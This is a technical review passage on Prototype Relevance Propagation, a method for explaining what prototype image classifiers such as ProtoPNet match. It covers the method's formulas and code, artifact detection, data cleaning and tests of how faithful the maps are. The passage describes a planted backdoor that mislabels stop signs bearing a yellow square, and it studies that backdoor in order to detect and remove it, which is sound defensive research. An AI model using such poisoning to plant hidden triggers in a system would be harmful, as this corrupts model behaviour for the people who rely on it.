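1. Set the relevance equal to the similarity score s, the largest value in the similarity map. In the example, s = 2.40.

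2. Pass all of it to the grid position where that maximum occurred:

   R_ij = s at the position of the maximum, and 0 at the other 48 positions

3. Divide it among the channels at that position. If d_c is the squared difference in channel c, then

   γ_c = 1 / (d_c + ε)

   R_c = γ_c / (Σ_k γ_k + ε) · s

With ε at 0.0001, the three values of γ are 99.0, 24.9 and 20.0. The channels receive 68.8%, 17.3% and 13.9% of the score, or about 1.65, 0.42 and 0.33.

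4. Go back through the convolutional layers with the αβ-rule, at α = 1 and β = 0. If the first channel's value came from contributions of 3, 2 and −4, its 1.65 becomes 0.99, 0.66 and 0.

5. At the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, use the bounded-input rule:

   R_i←j = (z_ij − l_i · w_ij⁺ − h_i · w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (z_kj − l_k · w_kj⁺ − h_k · w_kj⁻) · R_j

Here l and h are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a weight.

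In the last formula, the numerator for a positive weight is the weight times the pixel's height above the lowest value. For a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance below the highest value. If pixel values run from −2 to 2, a pixel at 1 has a numerator of 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 for a weight of 0.5, and 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 for a weight of −0.5. The zero point of pixel values is arbitrary, since programs usually shift and rescale them before passing them to the network, yet the ordinary rule would give no relevance to a pixel with a value of zero. The bounded-input rule can assign relevance to a dark pixel because it is dark, which seems right for a bird with black wing bars.

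The method gives every pixel in the full-resolution photograph a relevance value. Each map takes one backward pass, which adds 0.71 seconds on the graphics cards that Gautam and colleagues used, compared with 0.001 seconds for an upsampled heatmap. They consider the difference negligible because the maps are made only after training. That is true for the few matches a user would look at, but at the same speed, maps for all 2,000 prototypes of the bird classifier would take about 24 minutes per photograph.

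### What follows from the channel rule

The channel rule deserves the closest look because it is new and Gautam and colleagues do not derive it from the similarity formula. It is a plausible choice because it gives more relevance to channels that match well. The consequences below are derived from the formulas and not from experiments.

A channel that is weak in both patches receives as much relevance as one that is strong in both. If the test patch and the prototype both have 0.9 in one channel and 0.02 in another, both differences are zero and the two channels receive equal shares. Ordinary LRP would give the weak channel less, because an input near zero contributes almost nothing to a weighted sum. There is a case for equal shares here, since a shared absence of red shortens the distance between two patches just as a shared presence does.

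PRP has trouble tracing that absence back to pixels. ProtoPNet uses a sigmoid function to keep each channel between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.02 means that the weighted sum before the sigmoid was about −3.9. Suppose two inputs contributed +1 and −4.9 to this sum. With β = 0, the αβ-rule passes all of the channel's relevance to the input that contributed +1, even though that input worked against the low value that made the match. The input that contributed −4.9, which made the value low, receives no relevance. Some of the pixels in a PRP map may therefore be evidence for a feature that the network treated as absent.

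On the prototype's own training photograph, the latent patch and the prototype are identical, so the difference in every channel is zero. Every γ value is then 10,000, and each of the 128 channels receives 1/128 of the maximum score of 9.21, or about 0.072. The map therefore shows whatever contributed to the latent patch, with equal weight on every channel. It doesn't pick out the channels that separate woodpeckers from other birds, even though the training losses favor such channels.

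Strong matches in test photographs come close to the same situation, because ε sets a floor. The woodpecker head's squared distance of about 0.0014, spread over 128 channels, averages 0.000011 per channel, far below ε. A channel with an average difference gets 90% of the share of a perfectly matching channel, and one with five times the average difference still gets about 65%. The much weaker match with the Brewer's sparrow prototype averages 0.0024 per channel, so a perfectly matching channel would get 25 times as much as an average one. The channel rule therefore matters mainly for weak matches, whose maps can depend on a few channels that happen to coincide.

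The shares also don't measure how much the score would change if a channel matched the prototype better. In the three-channel example, if the first channel, which has most of the relevance, matched perfectly, the squared distance would fall to 0.09 and the score would rise from 2.40 to 2.49. A perfect match in the third channel, which has the smallest share, would raise the score most, to 3.04, because that channel differs most from the prototype. The first channel's relevance of 1.65 is its portion of the score under an agreed rule for dividing it, and no experiment on the network would produce that number.

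### Reading a PRP map

A PRP map shows which pixels produced the similarity score that the classifier used. When the heatmap highlights both of a bird's wings but the classifier used only the left wing's score, PRP starts from the left wing's grid position. Pixels on the right wing appear in the PRP map only if they influenced the left wing's latent patch.

The map can mark several separate areas even though it starts from one position, because a latent patch can draw on much of the photograph. Gautam and colleagues show one prototype's map for a stop sign that marks both the letters "ST" and a separate yellow square they had deliberately added to the data. Enlarging the single best grid position, as ProtoTree does, could only have marked one connected area.

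The map has no negative values because the score is always positive, and both the αβ-rule with β = 0 and the bounded-input rule only divide positive amounts. Pixels that made the match worse, perhaps those of a leaf across the bird's eye, therefore look the same as pixels that had no influence.

The map doesn't explain why the two parts count as alike. A user can make one map for the test photograph and another for the prototype's training photograph. Both may mark a bird's head, but neither shows whether the network responded to the head's colour, its outline or the texture of its feathers. The user still has to compare the two by eye, as with the original crops. Xu-Darme and colleagues stress that a saliency map is not an explanation by itself. In their account, the explanation is two cropped regions side by side, and the map only determines where to crop.

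A PRP map for one prototype doesn't explain why the model chose the class, either. That also requires the weights of the last layer and the scores of the other prototypes. In an appendix, Gautam and colleagues describe a version that starts from the class's total score. They divide the total among the similarity scores with the ε-rule, apply the channel rule to each prototype, add up the results at the latent grid and continue to the pixels as before. A prototype with a weight of 1 passes on its whole score, so for the woodpecker's head and wing the map would start from 6.499 and 4.392. Because every later step is proportional to the relevance it receives, the class map is in effect a weighted sum of the separate PRP maps. Negative weights add negative relevance, which Gautam and colleagues found helpful for sorting tampered images from clean ones. The class map doesn't show how other classes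 scored. The model chose the woodpecker because its total was higher than those of the 199 other classes, but the map of that total would look the same if another class had scored higher.

Drawing a box around the relevant areas of a PRP map can lose some of the map's precision. Schlinge and colleagues use PRP in their evaluation library but draw the box with ProtoPNet's rule, so it still includes everything between two separate relevant areas.

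### Preprint, article and code

The 2021 preprint and the journal article in *Pattern Recognition* describe the same method, with the same three forward computations, backward propagation rules and constants. The university's record dates Gautam and colleagues' article to November 2022 and lists it as peer-reviewed and as part of Srishti Gautam's 2024 doctoral thesis. The article drops the formula for the basic LRP rule and adds pseudocode and the timings. It also leaves out a preprint test that checked the maps against class scores as well as similarity scores.

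The preprint concluded that self-explaining models in general are "still very far from achieving the required quality of explanations", but the article limits this conclusion to ProtoPNet. The article also adds open questions, including how PRP behaves on other datasets and whether it helps with other prototype networks.

Gautam's code package *PRP* combines ProtoPNet's official code with an existing LRP implementation for ResNets and DenseNets. After training a ProtoPNet, the user enters the backbone, photograph and prototype number in a settings file and runs the program to get the map.

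A second script by Gautam, *prp.py*, adapts the method to ProtoVAE, a later model that compares one vector per image with its prototypes and so has no grid. The script computes 1/(d_c + ε) for each channel but, unlike the published formulas, neither divides by the sum over channels nor multiplies by the similarity score, so the relevances no longer add up to that score. It then calls PyTorch's standard backward function on the result. Unless other code changes this behavior, that function passes on the derivative of 1/(d_c + ε) instead of its value. A perfectly matching channel would then receive zero, and the other channels could receive negative amounts, which the published method rules out.

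The script also divides each map by its largest absolute value before colouring it, so a match that scored 0.6 would look as vivid as one that scored 6. Anyone comparing PRP maps should check the scores printed beside them and know which code produced the maps.

### Other backbones and other prototype networks

LRP can pass through a backbone if it has a rule for every type of layer. The settings in *prp.py* show what a convolutional network needs:

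| Part of the backbone | Treatment of relevance |
|---|---|
| First convolution | Bounded-input rule |
| Other convolutions | αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, ignoring biases |
| Batch normalisation (a fixed rescaling of each channel after training) | Merged into the convolution before it |
| ReLU and sigmoid | Passed on unchanged, since there is only one input |
| Max pooling | All to the largest value in the window |
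| Average pooling | In proportion to each value's contribution |
| Linear layer | ε-rule with ε = 0.000001 |
| Sum of two branches | Divided in proportion to what each branch added |

ResNets need the last row because their blocks add their input to their output. DenseNets join layer outputs end to end instead of adding them, so relevance only has to be sorted back to the layers it came from. VGG networks need only convolutions, ReLU and pooling. The method ignores biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, so the pixels receive all the relevance, including relevance for any part of a value that the network would have produced for a blank image.

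Gautam and colleagues used ResNet-34 in their experiments. For VGG-16, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reports results for the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in a classifier without prototypes. Across 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the animal's head covered a median of 21% of the image and received a median of 51% of the pixel relevance. The head received 2.5 times as much relevance per unit area as the body, but in the typical photograph about half of the relevance still lay outside the head. A crop around the strongest pixels would hide that spread.

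PRP also works with prototype networks other than ProtoPNet, though its first steps don't always fit them. Xu-Darme and colleagues applied it to ProtoTree, which uses a different similarity formula but still takes the score from a single grid position. In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues chose it to visualise ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet, which stores no prototype vectors. They cited the weakness of upsampling and the earlier comparison of methods by Xu-Darme and colleagues.

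ProtoPool's score is the maximum of the similarity map minus its average, so prototypes that match in only one place score higher. All 49 positions therefore affect the score, and 48 of them can only lower it. A trace that starts from the maximum leaves out the subtraction, so it explains the peak of the map rather than the exact score the classifier used. In PIPNet, each channel of the latent grid already serves as a similarity map. There are no differences between vectors to compute, so the channel rule, with its odd treatment of shared absences, does not apply. However, PIPNet passes the channels at each position through a softmax, so a prototype's value can rise because the other channels fell. A map that follows only the strongest channel would miss this.

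LRP is harder to apply to vision transformers than to convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from them through attention, which computes weighted sums. In a convolution the weights are fixed, so LRP can assign the whole product x_i · w_ij to the input. In attention the weights also depend on the image. If the product of 2 and 3 adds 6 to a sum, the basic rule does not determine how to divide the 6 between the two factors. Normalisation is also a problem. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers that can be merged into the layer before it, but transformers normalise each vector by its own mean and spread, so the same method does not work.

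PRP's first three steps would carry over to a transformer that produced a grid of vectors, since they concern only the prototype layer. PRP would still need a way to trace relevance from those vectors to the pixels. Variants of LRP for transformers exist. One, absLRP, produces maps for vision transformers, residual networks and older convolutional networks, according to the project description that Ecosyste.ms lists under *Advancing Attribution-Based Explainability through Multi-Component Evaluation and Relative Absolute Magnitude Propagation*. But absLRP explains a classifier's outputs, so someone would still have to connect it to a prototype's similarity score. Schlinge and colleagues left transformer backbones out of their comparison, partly for lack of implemented methods for visualising the prototypes.

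## What relevance maps showed about artifacts in the training data

Training photographs often contain artifacts, features that have nothing to do with the task but tend to accompany one class, such as a photographer's watermark. In the work that introduced PRP, Gautam and colleagues tested whether deleting a prototype that shows an artifact would stop the network from relying on that artifact, and found that it did not. Deletion had seemed like a simple repair because a prototype network that has learned an artifact should have at least one prototype that shows it.

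The experiments covered two kinds of artifact. A Clever Hans artifact enters the data by accident. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. An attacker plants a backdoor artifact, together with false labels, so that the network gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the artifact appears.

### A yellow square on the stop signs

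The main experiments use LISA, a dataset of video frames filmed from a moving car. Gautam and colleagues grouped its 47 types of traffic sign into five classes (stop, yield, speed limit, restriction and warning) and added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to some of the stop signs. In three versions of the training data, 100%, 50% or 20% of the stop signs had the square. In the fourth version, which planted a backdoor, 15% of the stop signs had the square and were labeled "speed limit". The researchers trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone and ten prototypes per class on each version.

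Each network then classified test photographs of stop signs twice, once with the square on every sign and once without. To attempt the repair, Gautam and colleagues looked through the upsampled heatmaps for prototypes that seemed to cover the square, deleted those prototypes and measured accuracy again. Finally, they refitted only the last layer. The table gives the percentage of stop signs that each network classified correctly.

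| Training data | Prototypes deleted | Test signs | Original network | After deletion | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | 6 and 8 | With square | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
| | | Without square | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Square on half of them | 4 and 9 | With square | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | | Without square | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Backdoor | 4 (speed limit) | With square | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
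| | | Without square | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |

The first network had learned to recognise the square much better than the sign. None of its ten stop-sign heatmaps clearly highlighted the square, but those of prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. Gautam and colleagues tested this by deleting prototypes singly and in pairs. Accuracy on signs with the square fell only when 6 or 8 was deleted, and it fell furthest, to 21.6%, when both were. Refitting the last layer then undid this apparent repair, bringing accuracy on signs with the square back to 88.8% while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%.

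The last layer receives only similarity scores, so the scores of the 48 remaining prototypes must differ between stop signs with and without the square. Otherwise, no choice of weights could have produced a gap of 50 points. Every stop sign in the training data had the square, so the refitting favoured any score that responded to it.

The table shows that deleting the two prototypes raised accuracy on clean stop signs from 6.5% to 38.2%, which is odd because both belonged to the stop-sign class. Deletion only removes their weighted scores from the totals, so on the signs that the network now got right, the prototypes must have raised some other class's score relative to the stop-sign score. Gautam and colleagues don't explain this result, but it suggests that the two prototypes did more than detect the square.

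The network trained with the square on half the signs gives much weaker evidence. Deleting prototypes 4 and 9 had no effect on signs with the square, which Gautam and colleagues take as further proof that the heatmaps misled them. But this network had also learned what a stop sign looks like, since it classified 94.6% of the clean ones correctly, so it could have lost all sensitivity to the square and still scored about 95% on the marked signs. Only the gap between its accuracy on clean and marked signs reflects the square, and that was 5.4 points before the repair and 5.5 points after it.

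The backdoor case is the most convincing. According to the heatmaps, only one of the ten speed-limit prototypes, prototype 4, had learned the square, and the other nine corresponded to real speed-limit signs. Deleting prototype 4 should then have removed most of the reason to call a marked stop sign a speed limit. But the network still misclassified 93.5% of marked stop signs before any refitting could have redirected the weights, and refitting raised the figure to 97.5%. Throughout, the network classified about 96% of clean stop signs correctly, so someone testing it only on clean photographs would have missed the problem.

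### What the heatmaps missed

Gautam and colleagues compared heatmaps and PRP maps for a marked stop sign, using the network trained with the square on half the signs. The heatmaps coloured broad areas, often beside the square rather than on it, and suggested that two of the ten prototypes had learned it. In the PRP maps, all ten prototypes gave relevance to the square, seven strongly and three weakly. In the backdoor network, PRP maps showed almost every speed-limit prototype responding to the square, including those taken from photographs of ordinary speed-limit signs.

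They also sorted the stop-sign prototypes by hand, according to where most of the relevance lay. One group mainly marked the square, another the lettering and a third the corners of the sign. They left out two prototypes that scored highly even on random noise and so seemed to have learned nothing specific.

The large receptive fields of a ResNet probably explain how one small square could affect so many prototypes, since features in patches far from the square can still contain information about it. Training also encourages this, because a square that appears in only one class helps reduce both the cluster loss and the separation loss.

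The deletion experiments fit the PRP maps better than they fit the heatmaps, but they show only that the remaining scores, taken together, carry information about the square. One strongly affected prototype could account for that, and so could eight weakly affected ones, so the experiments don't validate each prototype's map. A direct check would be to record every prototype's score on the same stop sign with and without the square. If most of a prototype's relevance lies on the square, its score should usually fall when the square is removed. Gautam and colleagues do not report that comparison for individual prototypes.

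The heatmaps were also less of a failure than this account suggests. In the first network they pointed, vaguely, to the two prototypes whose deletion did the most damage, but they did not show that other prototypes could take over. Those others made little difference under the original weights, and a PRP map would not have shown that either, because it leaves out the weights. Repairing a network requires finding every prototype that responds to the artifact, while explaining its current decisions requires knowing which of those prototypes the total depends on.

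### Artifacts that nobody planted

Researchers know where to look for a yellow square they added themselves, but PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, contains an artifact that went unnoticed for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how LRP maps exposed it. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a line of text naming their source, and an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of local image features) relied on that text to recognise horses. Cutting the text out of a horse picture weakened the classification considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

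Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on the same collection, leaving out the "person" class because so many of its pictures also belonged to other classes. The heatmap for one horse prototype covered the lower left of its photograph, which contained both grass and a watermark, so a user could not tell which mattered. The PRP map assigned high relevance to parts of the watermark's text. On a new horse photograph, the heatmap spread over much of the picture, while the PRP map again emphasised the watermark. Other prototypes corresponded to a horse's face, its legs or a rider.

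Here the PRP map gives the user information that the heatmap does not, but there is less evidence that it is right than in the traffic-sign experiments. Gautam and colleagues did not remove the watermark and measure the prototype's score again. This test matters because a network need not rely on every artifact in its data. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source text out of horse pictures, the output of a deep network they had fine-tuned on the same collection hardly changed.

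In *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022) combined X-rays from two public collections from different hospital systems and trained 11 ProtoPNets to detect pneumonia. The share of pneumonia images from hospital system 1 rose from 0% for the first network to 100% for the last, in steps of 10 percentage points. The images without pneumonia came from the two systems in the opposite proportions, which kept the classes equal in size.

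When each class came from only one system, the networks learned to detect the hospital. They scored close to 100% on test images with the same arrangement, close to 0% when Gautam and colleagues reversed it, and 50% on an even mixture. The network trained on balanced data did best on the even mixture, at 63.9%. The effect was milder on the easier task of separating normal from abnormal X-rays, where the balanced network reached 73.0%.

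PRP maps suggested that the networks had used the printed annotations on many X-rays as a clue. Prototypes began to mark this text as soon as the proportions moved from 50:50 to 60:40. Some prototypes marked chest tubes, drips and glucose bottles. As the data became more balanced, relevance moved towards the centre of the image, where the lungs are, though some prototypes still marked tubes. Balancing the hospitals cannot remove the tube shortcut, because patients with certain conditions are more likely to have a tube wherever they are treated.

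The accuracies show that the unbalanced networks recognised the hospital, but not how. The maps suggest that the networks used the printed text, which is plausible, but a difference in exposure or contrast between the two collections could have produced the same accuracies. Confirming the role of the text would require erasing it and testing the networks again.

### Sorting the contaminated images from the clean ones

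Since so many prototypes had absorbed the square, Gautam and colleagues proposed to clean the training data instead of the network. Their procedure uses the fact that every class has ten prototypes:

1. For each training image of the affected class, make ten PRP maps, one for each of the class's prototypes, and shrink them to 80 by 80 pixels.
2. Treat the ten maps as ten views of the same image, and let a multi-view clustering algorithm divide the images into two groups.
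3. Inspect the groups to see which one contains the artifact, delete its images and train a new network on the rest.

Co-Reg, the algorithm that gave the steadiest results, builds on spectral clustering. Spectral clustering links images more strongly the more similar their maps are, then looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Co-Reg does this for all ten views and adds a penalty when the views group the images differently. Another algorithm, CoMVC, trains a small neural network to encode each view, combine the encodings and assign the images to groups.

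Gautam and colleagues compared these with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which Lapuschkin and colleagues had introduced. SpRAy applies spectral clustering to a single LRP map per image, computed from the class score. On the horse pictures, it separated four classification strategies: one based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other signs of equestrian sport, and two on the source text, in portrait and in landscape pictures. It also revealed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges of the picture, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected the maps themselves.

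The table shows how well each method separated the images with a yellow square from the rest. The first figure is the percentage of images put in the right group. The second, in brackets, is the F1 score for the contaminated group, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the group contains most of the contaminated images and few clean ones. The preprint gives a single result for each method, and the journal article gives averages over repeated runs.

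| Training data | SpRAy, preprint | SpRAy, article | CoMVC, preprint | CoMVC, article | Co-Reg, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on half of stop signs | 64.7 (0.45) | 54.1 (0.68) | 100 (1.00) | 99.99 (0.99) | 99.6 (0.99) |
| Square on a fifth of them | 72.9 (0.04) | 75.9 (0.08) | 97.3 (0.92) | 82.3 (0.75) | 94.5 (0.86) |
| Backdoor | 97.6 (0.91) | 83.2 (0.21) | 78.6 (0.57) | 66.9 (0.76) | 99.4 (0.98) |

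SpRAy failed on both Clever Hans datasets. Its accuracy on each was below 80%, which is what a method would get by putting every image in the clean group when a fifth of the images contain the square.

For the backdoor, however, SpRAy reached 97.6% in the preprint, close to Co-Reg's 99.4%. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to negative relevance. The class score for "speed limit" includes negative contributions from the stop-sign prototypes, so a single LRP map can show evidence both for and against the class. A stop sign with a false label produces much more evidence against the class than a real speed-limit sign does. PRP maps have no negative values, so they cannot show this contrast.

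The journal article casts doubt on SpRAy's success. Its table gives SpRAy an average F1 score of only 0.21 on the backdoor, with a standard deviation of 0.24, although the text beside it still has the preprint's 0.91. CoMVC was also erratic, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 20.5 points when a fifth of the signs had the square. Only Co-Reg did well on all three datasets and had the same figures in the preprint and the journal article.

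It is less clear how much of this success is due to PRP. When half the signs had the square, Gautam and colleagues joined the ten PRP maps of each image end to end and gave them to SpRAy, which grouped only about 54% of the images correctly. Using the maps of any single prototype worked no better. In the best case, one group contained all 696 contaminated stop signs but also 643 of the 696 clean ones, so discarding it would have thrown away 96% of the images. The clustering algorithm therefore matters a great deal. But Gautam and colleagues do not report how well a multi-view algorithm does with the ten upsampled heatmaps that each image also has. Even a coarse heatmap might change enough when a square appears to reveal which images contain one.

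The test was also favourable, because there was only one artifact, it always looked the same, and the algorithms were set in advance to form two groups. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to work out what each group represents, and that they have not tried classes with several artifacts. The method also cannot help when every image of a class contains the artifact, because no clean images remain to train on. This was the case for the first traffic-sign network, which had the worst problem.

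Neither the preprint nor the article reports the accuracy of a network retrained on the cleaned data. When half the signs had the square, Co-Reg put only about six of the 1,392 images in the wrong group, so a retrained network would probably do well. Its performance is harder to predict in the backdoor case, because an attacker needs few examples and the experiments do not show how many can remain in the data before a new network learns the square again.

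### Correcting the network itself

Later researchers have returned to the original idea of correcting the prototypes, and some of their methods also change the backbone. One of these is ProtoPDebug, introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022). It shows a person each prototype with the training images that match it best. If a match looks like an artifact, the person marks it, and the program cuts that area out of the image and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. The person can also mark good matches to keep. The program then trains the whole network further with two extra penalties. One grows when any prototype of a class scores highly on a forbidden example, and the other when the prototypes score poorly on the examples to keep. The cycle repeats until the person finds no more artifacts.

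The experiment used five bird species, with coloured squares on the training photographs of three. With one marked example of each square, the network matched the performance of a network trained on clean photographs. A rival method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes for responding to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. It did not reach that performance even with marked pixels for every training image.

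Natural artifacts were harder to remove. On another set of five species, the network first learned branches and sky. After a correction, it stopped using the branches that one species often sat on, but learned a chain that also tended to appear with that species. The average F1 score eventually rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, where the test images came from different sources than the training images, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement that still left the network a poor diagnostic tool.

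ProtoPDebug uses upsampled heatmaps to show people where the artifacts are, so it has the weakness that Gautam and colleagues exposed. A person using it on the traffic signs might have marked two prototypes out of ten. The method partly compensates because its penalty applies to whichever prototype of the class scores highest on the forbidden example, whether or not anyone marked it. Bontempelli and colleagues report that the share of prototype activation falling on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88, but they calculated it from the same kind of heatmap, so the gains on test images are better evidence.

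Other methods leave the backbone unchanged. *But that's not why* (2022) describes a method that lets a user interactively mask or revise unwanted prototypes. It claims that this eliminates the effect of spurious features and lowers accuracy by 1.4% for masking and 2.9% for revision. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes Proto-RSet, which changes only the last layer. Proto-RSet estimates in advance the set of last-layer weights that give close to the lowest possible training loss. When a user rejects a prototype, it picks weights from that set that give the prototype no effect, or warns that there are none.

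In a test of Proto-RSet, 31 people without special training removed an average of 81 prototypes each from a bird classifier trained on photographs that had coloured squares for 100 of the 200 species. Proto-RSet needed 2.1 minutes of computing time per person, compared with 93.7 for ProtoPDebug. Accuracy on validation images fell by an average of 0.5 points with Proto-RSet and rose by 0.8 with ProtoPDebug, whose results varied much more depending on whose choices it used.

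This kind of repair is fast, but the traffic-sign experiments give reason to doubt that it removes the artifact. Proto-RSet guarantees that the rejected prototypes have no weight. It also keeps the loss low on training data that still contain the squares, which favours weights that use the squares through other prototypes. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight on a rather different one. The network could therefore still respond to the squares even if its accuracy is stable and the rejected prototypes have zero weight. The test that Gautam and colleagues used, comparing the same images with and without the artifact after the repair, would show whether it does.

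In a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes, ten appeared to duplicate others or to focus on areas outside the lesion. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet warned against removing the tenth, which seemed unrelated to the lesion, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The classifier may have depended on an artifact that the test images shared, or the prototype may have matched the lesion while its picture highlighted the wrong place.

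## How far relevance maps are themselves faithful

A PRP map is a post-hoc explanation, so its faithfulness needs testing too. Researchers have no correct map to compare it with, because nobody knows in advance which pixels produced a similarity score. Instead, they change the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure the effect on the score.

A deletion test masks a photograph's pixels in order of relevance, highest first. If the ranking is faithful, the score drops sharply after a few pixels are masked. An insertion test starts from a meaningless image and copies in the photograph's pixels in the same order, so the score rises early if the ranking is faithful. Both tests plot the score against the share of pixels changed, and the area under the resulting curve summarizes each test. A smaller area is better for deletion, and a larger area is better for insertion.

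### Rebuilding a stop sign from noise

Gautam and colleagues ran an insertion test, which they call a relevance ordering test, on the network trained with a yellow square on half of its stop signs. They picked 50 clean photographs of stop signs at random. For each prototype, they ranked a photograph's pixels by the PRP map and again by the upsampled heatmap, then copied the pixels into a random image in each order, recording the prototype's similarity score as they went. As a baseline, they also copied the pixels in random order. They averaged the results over all photographs and prototypes, then repeated the test with the square added to the same 50 signs. With and without the square, the score rose faster with the PRP ranking than with the heatmap ranking.

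A version of the test that appears only in the preprint used the same rankings but measured the total for the stop-sign class. PRP's curve was again much steeper. This is weaker evidence about the maps, because each map explains a single prototype, while the class total depends on all the prototypes. Even a perfect map of one prototype's match would not necessarily produce the steepest curve for the class total.

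Gautam and colleagues published these results as curves, without numerical values for the areas. The results come from one network and one class of traffic sign. The similarity score is the maximum over the whole grid, so in a partly rebuilt image it can come from a different grid position than the one PRP traced.

### Deleting up to 2% of a photograph

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran an independent deletion test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree that avoids the last problem, because they measured the score at the position of the original match. They deleted pixels in steps of 0.1%, up to 2% of the photograph. In a 224 by 224 photograph, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, the area of one of the 49 grid squares. After each step they divided the remaining score by the original one.

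The researchers compared upsampling and PRP with SmoothGrad, which adds noise to several copies of a photograph and averages the gradients. They used ten copies and multiplied the average gradient by the pixel values. They then applied a 5 by 5 blur to both the SmoothGrad and PRP maps to suppress isolated pixels.

Their areas have a maximum of 200, which means the score did not fall at all, so half the area is the average percentage of the score that remained. The table shows these percentages, where lower is better, first for the prototypes' own training photographs and then for matches in test photographs.

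| Network | Backbone | Photographs | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | Birds, cropped | 41 / 74 | 38.5 / 69.5 | 37 / 68 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | Birds, cropped | 39 / 71 | 31 / 60.5 | 37 / 66 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | Cars | 45.5 / 88 | 30.5 / 68 | 34 / 70.5 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | Birds | 98 / 95 | 76.5 / 65 | 90.5 / 82 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | Cars | 96 / 90.5 | 75 / 71 | 87.5 / 84 |

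Upsampling came last in every row. It failed most clearly with ProtoTree on birds, where deleting the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest lowered the score on the prototypes' own photographs by only 2%. PRP beat SmoothGrad everywhere except on ProtoPNet with VGG-19, where it lost by 1.5 points. That difference is small, and the averages were published without margins of error. The three methods were also close on ProtoPNet's other bird model. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, because even a random guess is likely to land on a bird that fills the picture.

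The rows for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are not comparable with each other. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes draw on larger areas, since with PRP its scores fell below a fifth of their original value only after about 7% of the pixels were removed, compared with less than 2% for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50. But ProtoPNet's steeper similarity formula also makes its scores fall sooner. On a prototype's own photograph, ProtoPNet's score drops by four fifths at a squared distance of 0.19, while ProtoTree's drops by that much at 1.61. The formulas could explain much of the gap, but not the similar delay in ProtoPNet with VGG-19, which uses the same formula as the ResNet-50 version.

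### A bias that the heatmap invented

The traffic-sign experiments showed that a poor map can hide a network's reliance on an artifact. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that a poor map can also suggest a bias where there may be none. They took the highest-scoring 2% of pixels in each map and compared them with the bird outlines that come with CUB-200-2011. If fewer than 5% of those pixels lay on the bird, they counted the prototype as showing background.

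By this measure, upsampling made 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes look like background, compared with 0.5%, a single prototype, for PRP. For the matches in test photographs, the figures were 51.9% and 0.5%. In one example, the network appeared from the upsampled heatmaps to be comparing two tree branches, but the PRP maps indicated that it was also using the birds. A user who trusted the upsampled heatmaps might have needlessly discarded a third of the prototypes. The differences were much smaller for ProtoPNet, which used cropped photographs. With ResNet-50, upsampling put 2.0% of the prototypes on the background and PRP put 1.3% there. With VGG-19, the figures were 15.4% and 10%.

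The 0.5% figure is easy to overinterpret because the threshold is so low. Only about 50 of the top 1,000 pixels have to fall on the bird, so a map with 94% of them in the background still passes. ProtoTree's heatmap is one connected blob that either hits the bird or misses it, while a PRP map can mark scattered areas and so has many more chances to touch it. Even 1,000 pixels scattered at random would usually pass if the bird filled clearly more than 5% of the picture. The result therefore shows that nearly all of ProtoTree's prototypes have some of their top PRP pixels on the bird, but not that they represent parts of birds.

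SmoothGrad placed 8.7% of the same prototypes on the background, 17 times as many as PRP. Comparing the maps with the birds' outlines cannot show which method is right, because a map that always highlighted the bird would score well whatever the network relied on. The deletion test is the better guide, and PRP scores far better on it for ProtoTree.

### What deletion does to a photograph

A photograph with pixels removed is unlike the network's training images. If the score falls, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the network may be reacting to the holes. Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped at 2% for this reason. The insertion test is more vulnerable to this problem because it begins with random pixels, and most of its curve is measured on unrealistic images. This test revealed the two stop-sign prototypes with high scores on noise.

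The problem affects some maps more than others, depending on their shape. An upsampled heatmap gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks, so deleting its top pixels leaves a single hole. Deleting the top pixels of a finer map can leave speckles, which create many new edges for a convolutional network to react to. This could explain some of PRP's advantage over upsampling, although the 5 by 5 blur reduces the effect. The effect cannot explain PRP's lead over SmoothGrad, which is equally fine-grained and went through the same blur. Deleting speckles at random positions would measure the effect directly.

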